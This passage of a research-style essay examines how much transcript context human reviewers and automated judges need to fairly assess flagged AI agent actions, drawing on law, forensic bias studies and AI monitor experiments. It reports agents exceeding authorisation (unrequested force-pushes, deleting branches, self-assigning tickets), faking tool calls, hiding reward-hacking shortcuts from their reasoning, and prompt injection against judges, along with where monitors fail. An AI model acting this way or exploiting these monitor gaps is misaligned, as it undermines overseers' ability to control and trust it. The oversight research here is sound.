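A defender of the fixed cut-off could fairly cite this history, in which one judge considered the same three minutes twice and reached opposite conclusions. The wider view let him take more facts into account, but he still had to decide how much each should count. Reviewers of agents will have the same trouble unless written rules cover matters such as whether a vague request can authorise an irreversible deletion.

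If the same person judges a short window and then the full transcript, the reversal rate will include some verdicts that changed simply because people are inconsistent. Asking some reviewers to judge the same window twice would give an estimate of how often that happens.

### What the actor knew

Judges may look back as far as they need to, but under *Graham v. Connor* (1989) they can't use facts that the officer learned only later. Dethorne Graham, who had diabetes, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a long queue and hurried out. Connor, a police officer, saw him go in and leave, became suspicious and stopped the car. The friend explained that Graham was having a sugar reaction, but backup officers handcuffed Graham and ignored pleas to get him sugar. Graham's foot was broken before Connor learned that nothing had happened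 in the shop.

The Supreme Court held that lower courts must judge force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, rather than with "the 20/20 vision of hindsight", but it didn't decide whether the force in this case was excessive. Under that test, the friend's explanation counts because the officers heard it before they used force, but the later news from the shop can't make Connor's first suspicion unreasonable.

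In *Barnes*, the same rule excludes facts that might sway a reader either way. Higginbotham reports in a footnote that investigators later found a loaded handgun under Barnes's seat and learned that he had a criminal record. Felix knew neither fact when he fired, so neither can justify the shooting. According to Fomby and Fomby, another driver had run up the unpaid tolls, but Felix didn't know that either, so it can't be held against him.

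They also write that nobody ever found marijuana in the car. That is some evidence about whether Felix smelled marijuana at all, though it doesn't make an honest suspicion unreasonable. A later fact can sometimes help establish what a person knew earlier.

It is usually easier to establish what an agent had been told, because the transcript contains most of it. The main exception is text that the harness dropped before the agent acted. A fair verdict, as defined earlier, also depends on what the agent could have known. An agent that deletes forty branches without running the one command that would show whether they are merged shouldn't benefit from failing to check.

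### Hiding the outcome

Knowing how a case ended can change an expert's opinion of what came before. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 cases in which patients had been harmed. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that changed only the severity of the injury, from temporary to permanent or from permanent to temporary. Each anaesthetist saw only one version of a case.

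When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. When they made the opposite change, it rose by 28 points. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 cases. The care was the same in both versions, so the anaesthetists' ratings depended partly on the outcome.

These anaesthetists were doing much the same job as a transcript reviewer, judging a professional's conduct from a written account after the event. The study doesn't show how large the effect would be for agents' actions, but there is no obvious reason to expect reviewers of software to avoid it. In the branch case, the agent knew the same things and issued the same command whether the deletion destroyed a week of a colleague's work or an administrator restored everything from a backup within minutes.

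The reviewer should therefore read the record up to the flagged action and write down a verdict before seeing what followed. This is more reliable than showing the reviewer everything at once and asking them to ignore what happened later.

Learning the outcome after giving a verdict may show the reviewer something they overlooked. If a colleague complains about lost work, for instance, the reviewer may go back and notice that the agent's listing had marked the branch as unmerged. That is a good reason to change the verdict, because the agent had the information when it acted. If the reviewer can't point to anything the agent knew or should have checked, the first verdict should stand.

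### The whole record

American administrative law, which governs how courts check the decisions of government agencies, has a practical arrangement that could let reviewers apply a rule with no time limit without reading every transcript from the beginning.

*Universal Camera Corp. v. NLRB* (1951) involved an employee whom the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers, had ordered a company to reinstate. The Board found that the company had fired him for testifying at a Board hearing, but the official who heard the witnesses had concluded otherwise. An appeals court upheld the Board's order without giving weight to that official's findings.

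The Supreme Court sent the case back. It held that a court can't uphold a finding by looking only at the evidence in its favour, and must consider "whatever in the record fairly detracts from its weight", including the findings the Board had rejected. The appeals court reconsidered the case and ruled for the company. Unlike in *Barnes*, considering more of the record changed the result.

Agency records can be enormous, and Congress didn't expect judges to read every page. Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to review "the whole record or those parts of it cited by a party". Any part of the record can matter, but the judge may rely on lawyers to find the relevant parts. The record also ends at the decision, because the Supreme Court said in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) that review should rest on what was before the official at that time.

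This is a good model for a review window. No entry should be left out just because it is old, but the reviewer can read a short selection if somebody has searched the rest of the transcript. The weakness, as with Rule 106, is that a flagged agent has no lawyer to do that search.

### Earlier events that change a verdict

At least five kinds of earlier event can change the verdict on an agent's action, and knowing them helps a reviewer search the transcript. The table shows an invented example of each for the branch deletion.

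| Earlier event | Example | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The user writes that merged branches on the server can go. | The agent may delete merged branches on the server, but no others. |
| Prohibition | The user writes that nothing on the server may change before the release. | The deletion is unauthorised, however old the branches are. |
| Warning | The agent opens a file stating that the nightly build depends on two of the older branches. | Deleting those two without asking is careless, even if the request seemed to cover them. |
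| Earlier refusal | The agent asks to delete one branch from the server, and the user says no. | The agent has no good reason to assume that a later, vague request covers the server. |
| Discovered fact | The agent's own listing shows that a colleague added work to a matching branch that morning. | The agent had reason to know that this branch was still in use. |

Who wrote the entry matters as much as what it contains. An agent can learn about a danger from a file or a web page, but text found there doesn't count as the user's permission. If the line "merged branches can go" came from a document the agent found on the server, the reviewer would still need to know whether the user had agreed to it.

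The reviewer also needs to see later messages on the same subject. Suppose that at nine in the morning the user forbids changes to the server, and at noon writes that the release is out and the agent can go ahead. A reviewer who saw only the first message would condemn a deletion that the user had permitted. If the permission came first and the ban later, a reviewer who saw only the permission would not know that the deletion was forbidden.

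Age affects instructions and facts differently. A prohibition from the first minute of a session still applies hundreds of steps later unless the user withdraws it or its condition is met, but a fact can go out of date in minutes. An agent might confirm at ten o'clock that a branch has been merged and delete it at four, after a colleague has added new work. A reviewer who sees only the ten o'clock check will think the agent was careful. The reviewer also needs to see the time of the deletion and whether the agent checked again.

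## How selection and the agent's own account distort a verdict

An excerpt can be accurate and reach back far enough but still lead a reviewer to the wrong verdict, because the verdict also depends on which entries are included and how they are presented. Another difficulty is that the agent under review wrote most of the explanations in the transcript.

### Omission, framing and format

Another case from Anthropic's incident log shows how an excerpt can mislead. A user told an agent, "cancel my job." The agent listed the jobs running on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic would block the deletion because the job might have belonged to someone else.

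If the excerpt contains only the request and the delete command, the agent looks like it simply did what it was told. The omitted query would have shown the reviewer that the agent guessed which job the user meant. An excerpt with all three entries can still bias the reviewer if its heading reads "Attempted destruction of another user's work", because that heading assumes the job belonged to another user. Some log viewers also print commands in full but hide tool outputs behind a click, so the agent appears to have acted without any information.

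The legal rules described earlier deal mostly with omission. Some of the most useful evidence on framing and format comes from experiments in which researchers showed people video of the same events in different ways.

### Camera angle and playback speed

American police usually film interrogations with the camera behind the interrogator, pointing at the suspect. *Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions* (Lassiter, Geers and colleagues, 2002) tested whether that angle affects verdicts by restaging the trial of Bradley Page, a student convicted of killing his girlfriend largely because of a confession that many experts consider coerced. Two cameras recorded the 30-minute confession simultaneously. One showed mainly the suspect, while the other showed the suspect and the detective equally, in profile.

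The researchers showed the three-hour trial to 205 mock jurors (132 students and 73 other adults). All of them heard the same words and evidence, but 31% of those who saw the camera angle that focused on the suspect's face voted guilty, compared with 15% of those who saw both men equally.

Warnings did not reliably help. The actor playing the judge told some jurors not to let the camera's position influence them. Of those who heard this at the end of the trial, 23% still convicted after seeing the suspect-facing version, compared with none of those who saw the other version. These subgroups had 14 to 32 people each, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from the warning. In an earlier experiment by the same group, 75% of people who saw a suspect-facing recording called the confession voluntary, compared with 42% of those whose recording showed both men. Participants who expected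 to justify their answers to a real judge studied the recording more carefully, but the bias persisted.

A third camera had filmed the detective from the suspect's side. Of 42 adults who watched the trial with either that version or the equal one, far fewer convicted after seeing the version that showed the detective. It isn't certain that Page was innocent, so this result alone doesn't show that their verdicts were more accurate. But Lassiter and colleagues also describe a later study based on Peter Reilly, whom a court had convicted of killing his mother before new evidence cleared him. People who watched the interrogator were again less likely to think the suspect guilty, and because Reilly had been cleared, their judgments were more accurate.

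A window that lists only an agent's commands is like the camera pointed at the suspect. Suppose an agent skips a safety check before releasing some software. The commands show that it skipped the check, but not that the user had written "skip the check if it fails again" or that the check had since failed twice. A window made up mostly of the user's demands could instead make the agent look as if it had no choice. A window that shows each command next to the message or output that prompted it comes closest to the equal camera angle.

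Playback speed can also change how deliberate an action looks. Converse, Caruso and Burns (2016), in *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, ran four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a murder and replays of violent contact in American football. In the first, participants acted as jurors and watched a robber shoot a shop worker, either at normal speed or in slow motion (Quartz, *Researchers say slow-motion videos can make us think alleged criminals are guilty*). People who watched in slow motion tended to judge the action more intentional, partly because they felt the person had had more time to think.

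Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* reports that slow motion biased viewers even when they knew how much time had really passed. In four further experiments with 2,737 people, the same researchers found that showing viewers both speeds reduced the bias without removing it.

Experience may protect some people from the effect of slow motion. *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* found no significant difference in how elite football officials rated intent at the two playback speeds. But in *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, slow motion led referees to choose harsher penalties, especially for high-impact tackles. Both results could be right, since the first study measured judgments of intent and the second measured punishments.

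Reading a transcript is like watching a video in slow motion. An agent may list some branches, write a pattern and issue a deletion within a few seconds, and a reviewer who then spends ten minutes on those three steps could easily get the impression that the agent had many chances to stop. The video experiments don't establish that this happens with text, and seconds are a poor measure of how much a model has reasoned. Still, it takes almost no effort to print the time of each step and mark where the agent produced reasoning between steps.

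### What a sceptical reader can infer

A reader who knows that an interested party chose the evidence can allow for it. The classic economic argument about this is in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In its model, a salesman knows the quality of a product and may reveal it, stay silent or be vague, but he can't lie. The buyer knows this, so he assumes that anything the salesman withholds is bad news.

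Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10, each value is equally likely, and the buyer pays a price equal to the quality they expect. If every salesman stayed silent, the buyer would expect the average, 5.5, so salesmen with products rated 6 or more would do better by proving their quality. The buyer would then expect a silent salesman's product to be rated between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so salesmen with a 4 or a 5 would speak up as well. That lowers the average for silence to 2, and the salesman with a 3 reveals it. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the salesman with a 1 has nothing to gain from speaking.

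Vagueness doesn't help the salesman either. Let his true quality be $\theta$, and let him report a set of values $S$ that must contain $\theta$, such as "at least 4". A fully sceptical buyer assumes the worst value in the set:

$$\hat{\theta}(S) = \min S \le \theta$$

No truthful report can make the buyer expect more than $\theta$, and the salesman gets exactly $\theta$ by reporting it precisely. The salesman therefore discloses everything because the buyer is sceptical, even though the buyer cannot search the salesman's files.

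This argument depends on the buyer knowing that the salesman has the information. Transcript reviewers often don't know whether a missing piece of evidence exists, so selection still matters. They can't rely on letting the agent's developer pick the excerpt, assuming the worst about every gap, and waiting for the developer to fill it.

The economist Ronald Dye analysed this problem in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). A simple version shows how much changes. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the salesman has a test report proving it with probability $p$. Otherwise he has no report, and he can't prove that he has none. A salesman with a report shows it only if the quality is above some threshold $t$. At the threshold he is indifferent, so $t$ must equal the quality that the buyer expects after silence:

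$$t = \frac{(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + p\,t\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{(1-p) + p\,t}$$

The first term in the numerator stands for salesmen without a report, whose products average ½. The second stands for those hiding a report below $t$, whose products average $t/2$. Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}$$

If the buyer is certain that a report exists, $p$ is 1, the threshold is zero and salesmen disclose every report, as in Milgrom's model. If $p$ is 0.75, the threshold is one third, so salesmen successfully hide the worst third of reports. Even if $p$ is 0.96, they hide the worst sixth. They can do this because the buyer can't distinguish a salesman who is hiding a report from an honest one who has none.

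In the branch case, a reviewer who sees no message about the shared server can't tell whether the user never wrote one or the excerpt omits it. Assuming the worst would condemn agents whose users never mentioned the server.

Other assumptions also fail. The salesman can't forge his evidence, but METR's investigators found agents faking tool calls. The buyer knows that the salesman wants a high price, but a reviewer may not know which way a selection is biased. The salesman also discloses more when the buyer is sceptical, but a reviewer's suspicion won't make a search program find a message it missed because it used the wrong keyword.

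People may also be less sceptical than the model requires. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in a laboratory game (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021). Players who held information often withheld bad news, and the players who had to guess it underestimated how bad it was.

Part of the model can be made to hold for transcripts, because software can count their entries. If the log shows nine messages from the user before the flagged action and the excerpt contains four, the program that stores the log can print both numbers. The reviewer then knows that five messages are missing and can ask for them. The count has to come from that program rather than from whoever chose the excerpt. The count won't include an approval that the user gave by phone.

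### Judges who saw only quotations

Researchers have tested how well people judge a long text from passages that somebody else picked. Most of this work is about debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems in which two experts argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge decides. The early studies used hard multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles that only the experts had read.

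In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave judges one written argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make judges more accurate, but passages that people had selected from the text did. In a second study that year, the researchers added a round of counter-arguments, which didn't help either. For agent review, this suggests showing reviewers the relevant transcript entries before any argument about them.

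Michael and colleagues (2023) got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges saw only the experts' arguments and the short quotations the experts chose to reveal, and could question the experts over several rounds. The judges were right 84% of the time in debates and 74% of the time in consultancy. In consultancy, a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

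In the consultancies, 52% of errors happened because the expert kept the relevant evidence from the judge, while in the debates, 46% happened because the honest expert made a mistake, such as failing to bring out the best passage. More skilful experts should therefore make consultancy worse and debate better. An agent explaining its own flagged action to a reviewer is in the consultant's position, as is an automated judge defending its own flag.

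Later experiments replaced the human experts with language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) reported that human judges reached 88% accuracy after debates between models, compared with 60% without help. Software marked which quotations appeared in the text, so debaters couldn't invent evidence unnoticed. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy throughout. Judges also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but on other tasks the results of that comparison were mixed.

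A reviewer with a short window has the same disadvantage as those judges, so the findings support the earlier suggestion of a second reader who looks for what the first one left out. A second reader would probably help less than the findings suggest, because each question put to the judges had one right answer and an expert was always assigned to argue for it. In a review, both readers may overlook the message that settles the case, or the right verdict may depend on an approval that neither can find.

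### An automated judge that never reads the agent's explanation

Anthropic limited the agent's influence over its judge by removing the agent's prose from what the judge reads. In Claude Code's auto mode, introduced in 2026, an automated judge decides whether an action may run, instead of a person clicking "approve". Many actions skip this check, because the agent may freely read and search files, and edit those inside the project folder, where version control records changes. The judge assesses the rest, including shell commands, web requests, and the creation of more agents.

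The judge sees the user's messages and the executable part of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's messages, its descriptions of the calls, and all tool outputs. The judge is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It is also instructed to consider real effects, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge evaluates the script's contents.

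The judge doesn't see the agent's prose, so the agent can't talk the judge into a bad decision with a line such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". Tool outputs are also excluded because a web page or file may contain planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection. A separate program scans those outputs before they reach the agent and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

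Anthropic compared this selection, users' messages plus tool calls, with two others on its collection of cases where agents overstepped. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the judge worse. The judge missed the fewest oversteps when it saw only tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic included users' messages as a compromise.

This is direct but thin evidence that a larger window can reduce accuracy. Anthropic gives the direction of each change but not the size, and it describes adding the agent's prose and the tool outputs together, so either could have reduced accuracy. Its explanation is that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. A human reviewer might be affected by both difficult reading and the agent's framing, but a tidy layout would help only with the reading.

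The judge works in two stages. A fast filter, told to err towards blocking, decides whether to flag each action. If it flags one, the same model reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of benign actions, and the full system blocked 0.4%. But on the 52 real cases of overstepping, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%, because the second stage's reasoning led it to approve some actions that the filter had flagged.

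With only 52 cases, 17% is about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The causes of the misses are more informative than the rate. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger and found real evidence of the user's consent, but didn't check whether that consent covered the action. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of code changes proposed for a shared project). The agent then force-pushed, which overwrites the project's recorded history. Tidying a pull request can involve force-pushing, but the user hadn't mentioned it. In another kind of miss, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the judge treated that as standing permission.

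More context wouldn't necessarily have prevented these errors, because the judge already had the user's words. A human reviewer could make the same mistake with the branch deletion by finding "clean up old branches" and stopping there. Putting the user's exact words next to a plain description of what the command would change, and asking whether the words cover that change, should help. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no fix that was worth the other errors it caused.

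The design also hides where information came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the judge can't tell whether the agent found the name in a tool's output or made it up. Anthropic accepts this loss because leaving out tool outputs protects the judge from prompt injection. That is reasonable for a gate that can send the agent back to try something safer, but not for a reviewer. A fair verdict depends on what the agent knew, and tool outputs are the main record of that. In the branch case, for example, the listing that marked a branch as unmerged is a tool output.

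Tool outputs are also less dangerous for a human reviewer than for an automated judge. A person may believe a false statement in a file, but is unlikely to obey a command hidden in it. The excerpt given to the reviewer should therefore include the outputs that the action depended on, labelled as tool outputs.

Anthropic has since restored some of the missing facts in another way. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the judge more information about its surroundings. For example, the judge now gets the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work, and whether the destination is public or private before the agent sends code elsewhere. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12%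 to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

These facts come from software that checks the project directly, so the judge doesn't have to trust the agent's description. Anthropic also added explicit rules about sharing data, so the extra information may not be the only reason for the improvement. But the two results are consistent if context helps when it comes from a reliable source and hurts when an interested party wrote it.

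### What the agent's reasoning can still reveal

Removing the agent's account sometimes removes the best evidence of what the agent was trying to do. An agent that copies a customer list to a new folder may be making a backup or preparing to leak it. The command is the same in both cases, but the reasoning before it may state the purpose. Anthropic therefore treats the monitoring of reasoning as a complement to its judge. Someone who reads the reasoning can catch a bad intention behind an action that looks harmless, and the judge can still catch a harmful action when the reasoning seems innocent.

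The account can also clear an agent. Suppose it wrote, just before deleting a folder, "The checksums match, so this is a duplicate." A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and matching codes indicate identical files. The reviewer shouldn't accept the sentence as proof, but can use it to look for the step that compared the checksums, which they might not otherwise have known to check.

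However, the reviewer learns less when the account mentions nothing suspicious. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported tests in which researchers gave earlier models questions containing hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only 25% of the time.

Training can make such omissions more common. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a result from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google examined a small training run, not used for any product, in which the grading had penalised shortcuts (ways of scoring well without properly doing the task) that showed up in the model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose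 from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the grade, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. It was one small run, so the percentages may not hold for other models.

Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that an agent did or did not take a shortcut, and that an agent that took none would never mention one. If the reviewer then finds no mention of a shortcut in the reasoning, the chance that the agent took one falls from 50% to about 10% ($0.112/1.112$) for the model from the start of training, but only to about 27% ($0.364/1.364$) for the model from the end. Reasoning that mentions no shortcut is still evidence that the later model took none, but much weaker evidence, and a reviewer usually doesn't know how a model's training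 treated its reasoning.

A reviewer should take an admission seriously however the model was trained, for example if the agent wrote "the user said no, but I can get around that" before it acted. Reasoning from before the action can show what the agent had in mind, but an explanation written after somebody objected may be an attempt to defend the action.

### Revealing the facts in a fixed order

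Forensic scientists also have to weigh the value of extra information against the risk that it will sway them. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, gave five experienced fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that they had declared a match years before and didn't now recognise. The researchers said the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly matched a man to the 2004 Madrid train bombings, but asked the examiners to ignore that and judge the prints alone. Three now said that the prints did not match, one couldn't decide, and one stood by the original answer. The sample is tiny, but each expert was judging the same prints as before.

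One remedy is sequential unmasking, which Krane and colleagues proposed in 2008 for DNA analysis. The analyst interprets the crime scene sample and records the result before seeing the suspect's DNA profile. Otherwise, the analyst may find the suspect's profile in an ambiguous sample because they are looking for it. Itiel Dror and colleagues extended the method to other forensic comparisons in 2015. Examiners may revise their first analysis after seeing more, but only within limits and with a record of the change.

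In *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded*, Dror and Kukucka (2021) later adapted the idea to decisions that don't involve comparing two samples. They suggest ordering the information an examiner sees by how relevant it is, how objective it is, and how strongly it might bias the examiner, with relevant, objective material first and more suggestive material later.

A reviewer judging a flagged action would first read the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the outputs it received before acting, then write down a verdict and how confident they are. Only after that would they read the agent's reasoning and explanations, along with the automated judge's reasons for raising the flag, which can bias a reviewer just as much. If the verdict changes, the reviewer would name the transcript entry that changed it. The agent's claim that a folder was a duplicate would not be enough, but the step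 in which the checksums matched would be. An admission of intent written before the action could be enough by itself. The reviewer would read what happened after the action last, for the reasons given earlier.

This order keeps the agent's account available without letting it shape the reviewer's first impression. It takes longer than reading everything once, and people can become attached to a verdict they have written down, so some may dismiss a good explanation because it came second. Letting reviewers record "can't tell yet" as a first verdict should reduce that problem. That option also helps when a command makes no sense without the agent's description of it.

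Keeping the verdicts that reviewers gave before and after reading the agent's account also makes it possible to test whether the account misleads them. If experts have already settled some of the cases from the full transcript, whoever runs the reviews can check both sets of verdicts against the experts'. If the later verdicts are wrong more often, reviewers of that agent would do better without its account.

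## How accuracy changes as the reviewer sees more

Several research groups have given judges the same items with different amounts of context, from none to the full record, which tests more than comparing a reviewer's verdicts before and after one addition. The experiments with people used film recommendations and translations, while those on agents' transcripts mostly used automated judges, so neither kind applies directly to a person reviewing a flagged action.

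### People rating film recommendations

In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) used 40 conversations in which one person asked for films to watch and another recommended some. The conversations typically had 10 or 11 messages, averaging 14 words each. Crowd workers rated selected replies after seeing none of the earlier turns, three of them, or seven, which counted as the full history. Three workers judged whether each reply was relevant to the request, and three judged how useful it was on a three-point scale. The workers rating usefulness also saw the film-seeker's next message.

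The researchers had no ratings from the original film-seekers, so they couldn't check which labels were right. They measured how well the workers agreed with each other instead. Raw agreement is a poor measure because two people who choose labels at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two workers each call half the replies relevant, they would agree on 50% by chance, so agreeing on 85% gives a kappa of 0.70.

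| What workers saw besides the current exchange | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier turns | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier turns | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The film-seeker's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary written by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the film-seeker wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Workers agreed more about relevance as they saw more of the conversation. Their agreement about usefulness peaked at three turns of history, and at seven it was lower than with no history. Siro and colleagues attribute the drop to conflicts between the history and the next message. For example, the recommender might suggest a film that had already come up, and the film-seeker might say they would watch it. Workers who had seen the earlier mention could reasonably disagree about whether the reply was useful.

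Workers who saw no history gave the most favourable ratings, probably because they had no evidence against the reply. If reviewers of agents behave the same way, showing them too little of the transcript will produce more misses than false alarms.

Between no history and the full history, 39% of relevance labels and 85% of usefulness labels also changed. Some of that change is ordinary disagreement rather than people changing their minds, because the same people didn't necessarily rate both versions. Disagreement can't explain all of it, because workers choosing at random among the three usefulness labels would have matched about a third of the time, and these workers matched only 15% of the time.

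The film-seeker's first request was the most useful addition. The researchers found it by searching for phrases such as "looking for" and "recommend me". Workers who saw this request agreed more than workers who read all seven turns. GPT-4's summaries helped less, and workers complained that they didn't convey the film-seeker's emotions.

People can agree on a wrong label, though, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have happened with the first request. The people looking for films also tended to say what they wanted early and stick to it. But an agent's user may add a restriction two hours into a session, and a reviewer who sees only the opening request would miss it.

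### Single sentences and whole documents

Translation researchers have studied the same problem. By 2018, some had reported that machine translation of Chinese news into English was as good as professional translation. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked people to compare human and machine translations as isolated sentences and as whole documents. Raters preferred the human translations more strongly when they read whole documents. Raters who see only isolated sentences can't notice some errors, such as a name spelled differently in two paragraphs.

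Translators, like the crowd workers, judged machine output more favourably when missing context kept them from seeing errors of coherence. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level* (2021) cites later work by Läubli's group, which recommended rating whole documents for this reason.

Castilho, Popović and Way (2020), in *On Context Span Needed for Machine Translation Evaluation*, surveyed three kinds of text to find out how much surrounding text a rater needs. They found some common patterns, but the necessary span depended heavily on the kind of text and the target language. A fixed number of transcript steps is also unlikely to suit every agent action, since a reviewer has different questions to answer about deleting a file than about emailing a customer.

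Context can also affect ratings in ways that have little to do with the item being rated. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* reports that raters' scores for individual sentences could change when researchers made the surrounding translation worse. Similarly, a reviewer who has just read forty clumsy steps might judge a sensible deletion too harshly.

Sim, in *Comparing Agreement in Sentence and Document Level MT Evaluation*, describes a small study by Castilho in which raters of machine translations agreed less about accuracy of meaning when they scored whole documents, probably because good and bad sentences were mixed together. For agents, this suggests letting the reviewer read much of the transcript but asking for a verdict on one action at a time.

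### Five windows for an automated judge

Caldwell and colleagues came closest to testing review windows directly. They asked eight language models to judge the 4,897 tool calls that their penetration testers had labelled, using five windows ranging from only the general policy and the call to the full history the testers had seen. Each model's score therefore measures how closely its verdicts matched those the testers reached with the full history.

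The study reports three measures. Recall is the share of real violations that the judge flags, so a recall of 0.80 means that it misses 20% of them. Precision is the share of its flags that are real violations. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. Only 7.7% of the calls were violations, so a judge that flagged every call would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.077 and an F1 of about 0.14.

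The table compares GLM-5.2, which had the highest F1 of the eight judges, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose scores changed very differently with more context. Each cell gives precision, recall and F1, in that order.

| What the judge saw | GLM-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| General policy and the proposed call | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.40 / 0.01 / 0.01 |
| The above and the user's request | 0.40 / 0.79 / 0.53 | 0.42 / 0.81 / 0.55 |
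| The above and earlier tool calls | 0.50 / 0.87 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.43 / 0.49 |
| The above and summaries of tool outputs | 0.51 / 0.86 / 0.64 | 0.59 / 0.40 / 0.48 |
| Full history, including the agent's reasoning | 0.53 / 0.86 / 0.66 | 0.58 / 0.44 / 0.50 |

Without the user's request, the judges missed almost every violation. Their median recall was 0.005, or about two of roughly 377 violations. When they saw the request, their recall rose to between 0.60 and 0.94. In one example from the paper, an agent was testing a helpdesk system, and the user had limited it to reading tickets and forbidden it to change who owned them. The agent proposed a web request that would assign a ticket to its own account. The system's documentation listed that function, so the call looks routine to a judge that doesn't know about the restriction.

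Adding more history helped some judges and hurt others. When GLM-5.2 saw the earlier tool calls, its misses fell from about 80 to 48 and its false alarms from about 440 to 320. Adding tool outputs and the agent's reasoning then made little difference, although the full history cost almost twice as much to process as the request and tool calls alone.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 became much more permissive when it saw the full history. With the request alone, it missed about 72 violations and raised about 415 false alarms. With the full history, it raised only about 115 false alarms but missed about 213 violations, more than half of the total. The extra history apparently gave it more reasons to approve calls.

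Four of the eight judges had a higher F1 with the full history than with the request alone, while the other four did best with the request alone. Recall fell for at least five of the eight. Anthropic's comparison of inputs, described earlier, also showed that a judge can do worse with more material. Caldwell and colleagues tested several judges, so their results also show that the effect depends on which model is judging.

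The testers' own scores show how well a judge could hope to do. The researchers compared each tester with the majority of the other four and got an average F1 of 0.78 (range 0.63 to 0.89). The best automated judge reached 0.66 with the same information. Any two testers agreed on roughly 95% of calls, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.64. Violations were so rare that two people who each flagged 7.7% of calls at random would agree about 86% of the time.

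Seeing the request probably helped the judge more in this study than it would in ordinary use, because each task began with a message that set out both the goal and the limits, much as the film-seekers stated their preferences at the start. The study covered only security testing. The researchers ran each combination of judge and window once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. They also didn't test agents that tried to mislead the judge, and such agents could make the wider windows less reliable.

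### Recent steps or the whole run

A window of recent steps is easy to produce automatically, and two studies tested versions of it. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measured how soon an automated judge detects that a coding agent has started doing something harmful. The judge went through each run one step at a time, and the study varied how many earlier steps the judge could see.

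Their main metric is the early intervention rate. Let $s_r$ be the first harmful step and $s_d$ the step at which the judge first raises a flag. The detection counts as early if

$$s_r \le s_d \le s_r + 3$$

A flag before $s_r$ earns no credit, because the agent hadn't yet done anything wrong. The rate is the number of early detections divided by the number of harmful runs that the judge flagged at any point. Harmful runs that the judge never flagged don't affect the rate, so a judge could score well while missing most of them. Multiplying the rate by recall gives the share of all harmful runs that the judge caught in time.

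| Earlier steps shown | Early intervention rate | Recall | Share of all harmful runs caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.58 | 30% |
| Three | 0.56 | 0.60 | 34% |
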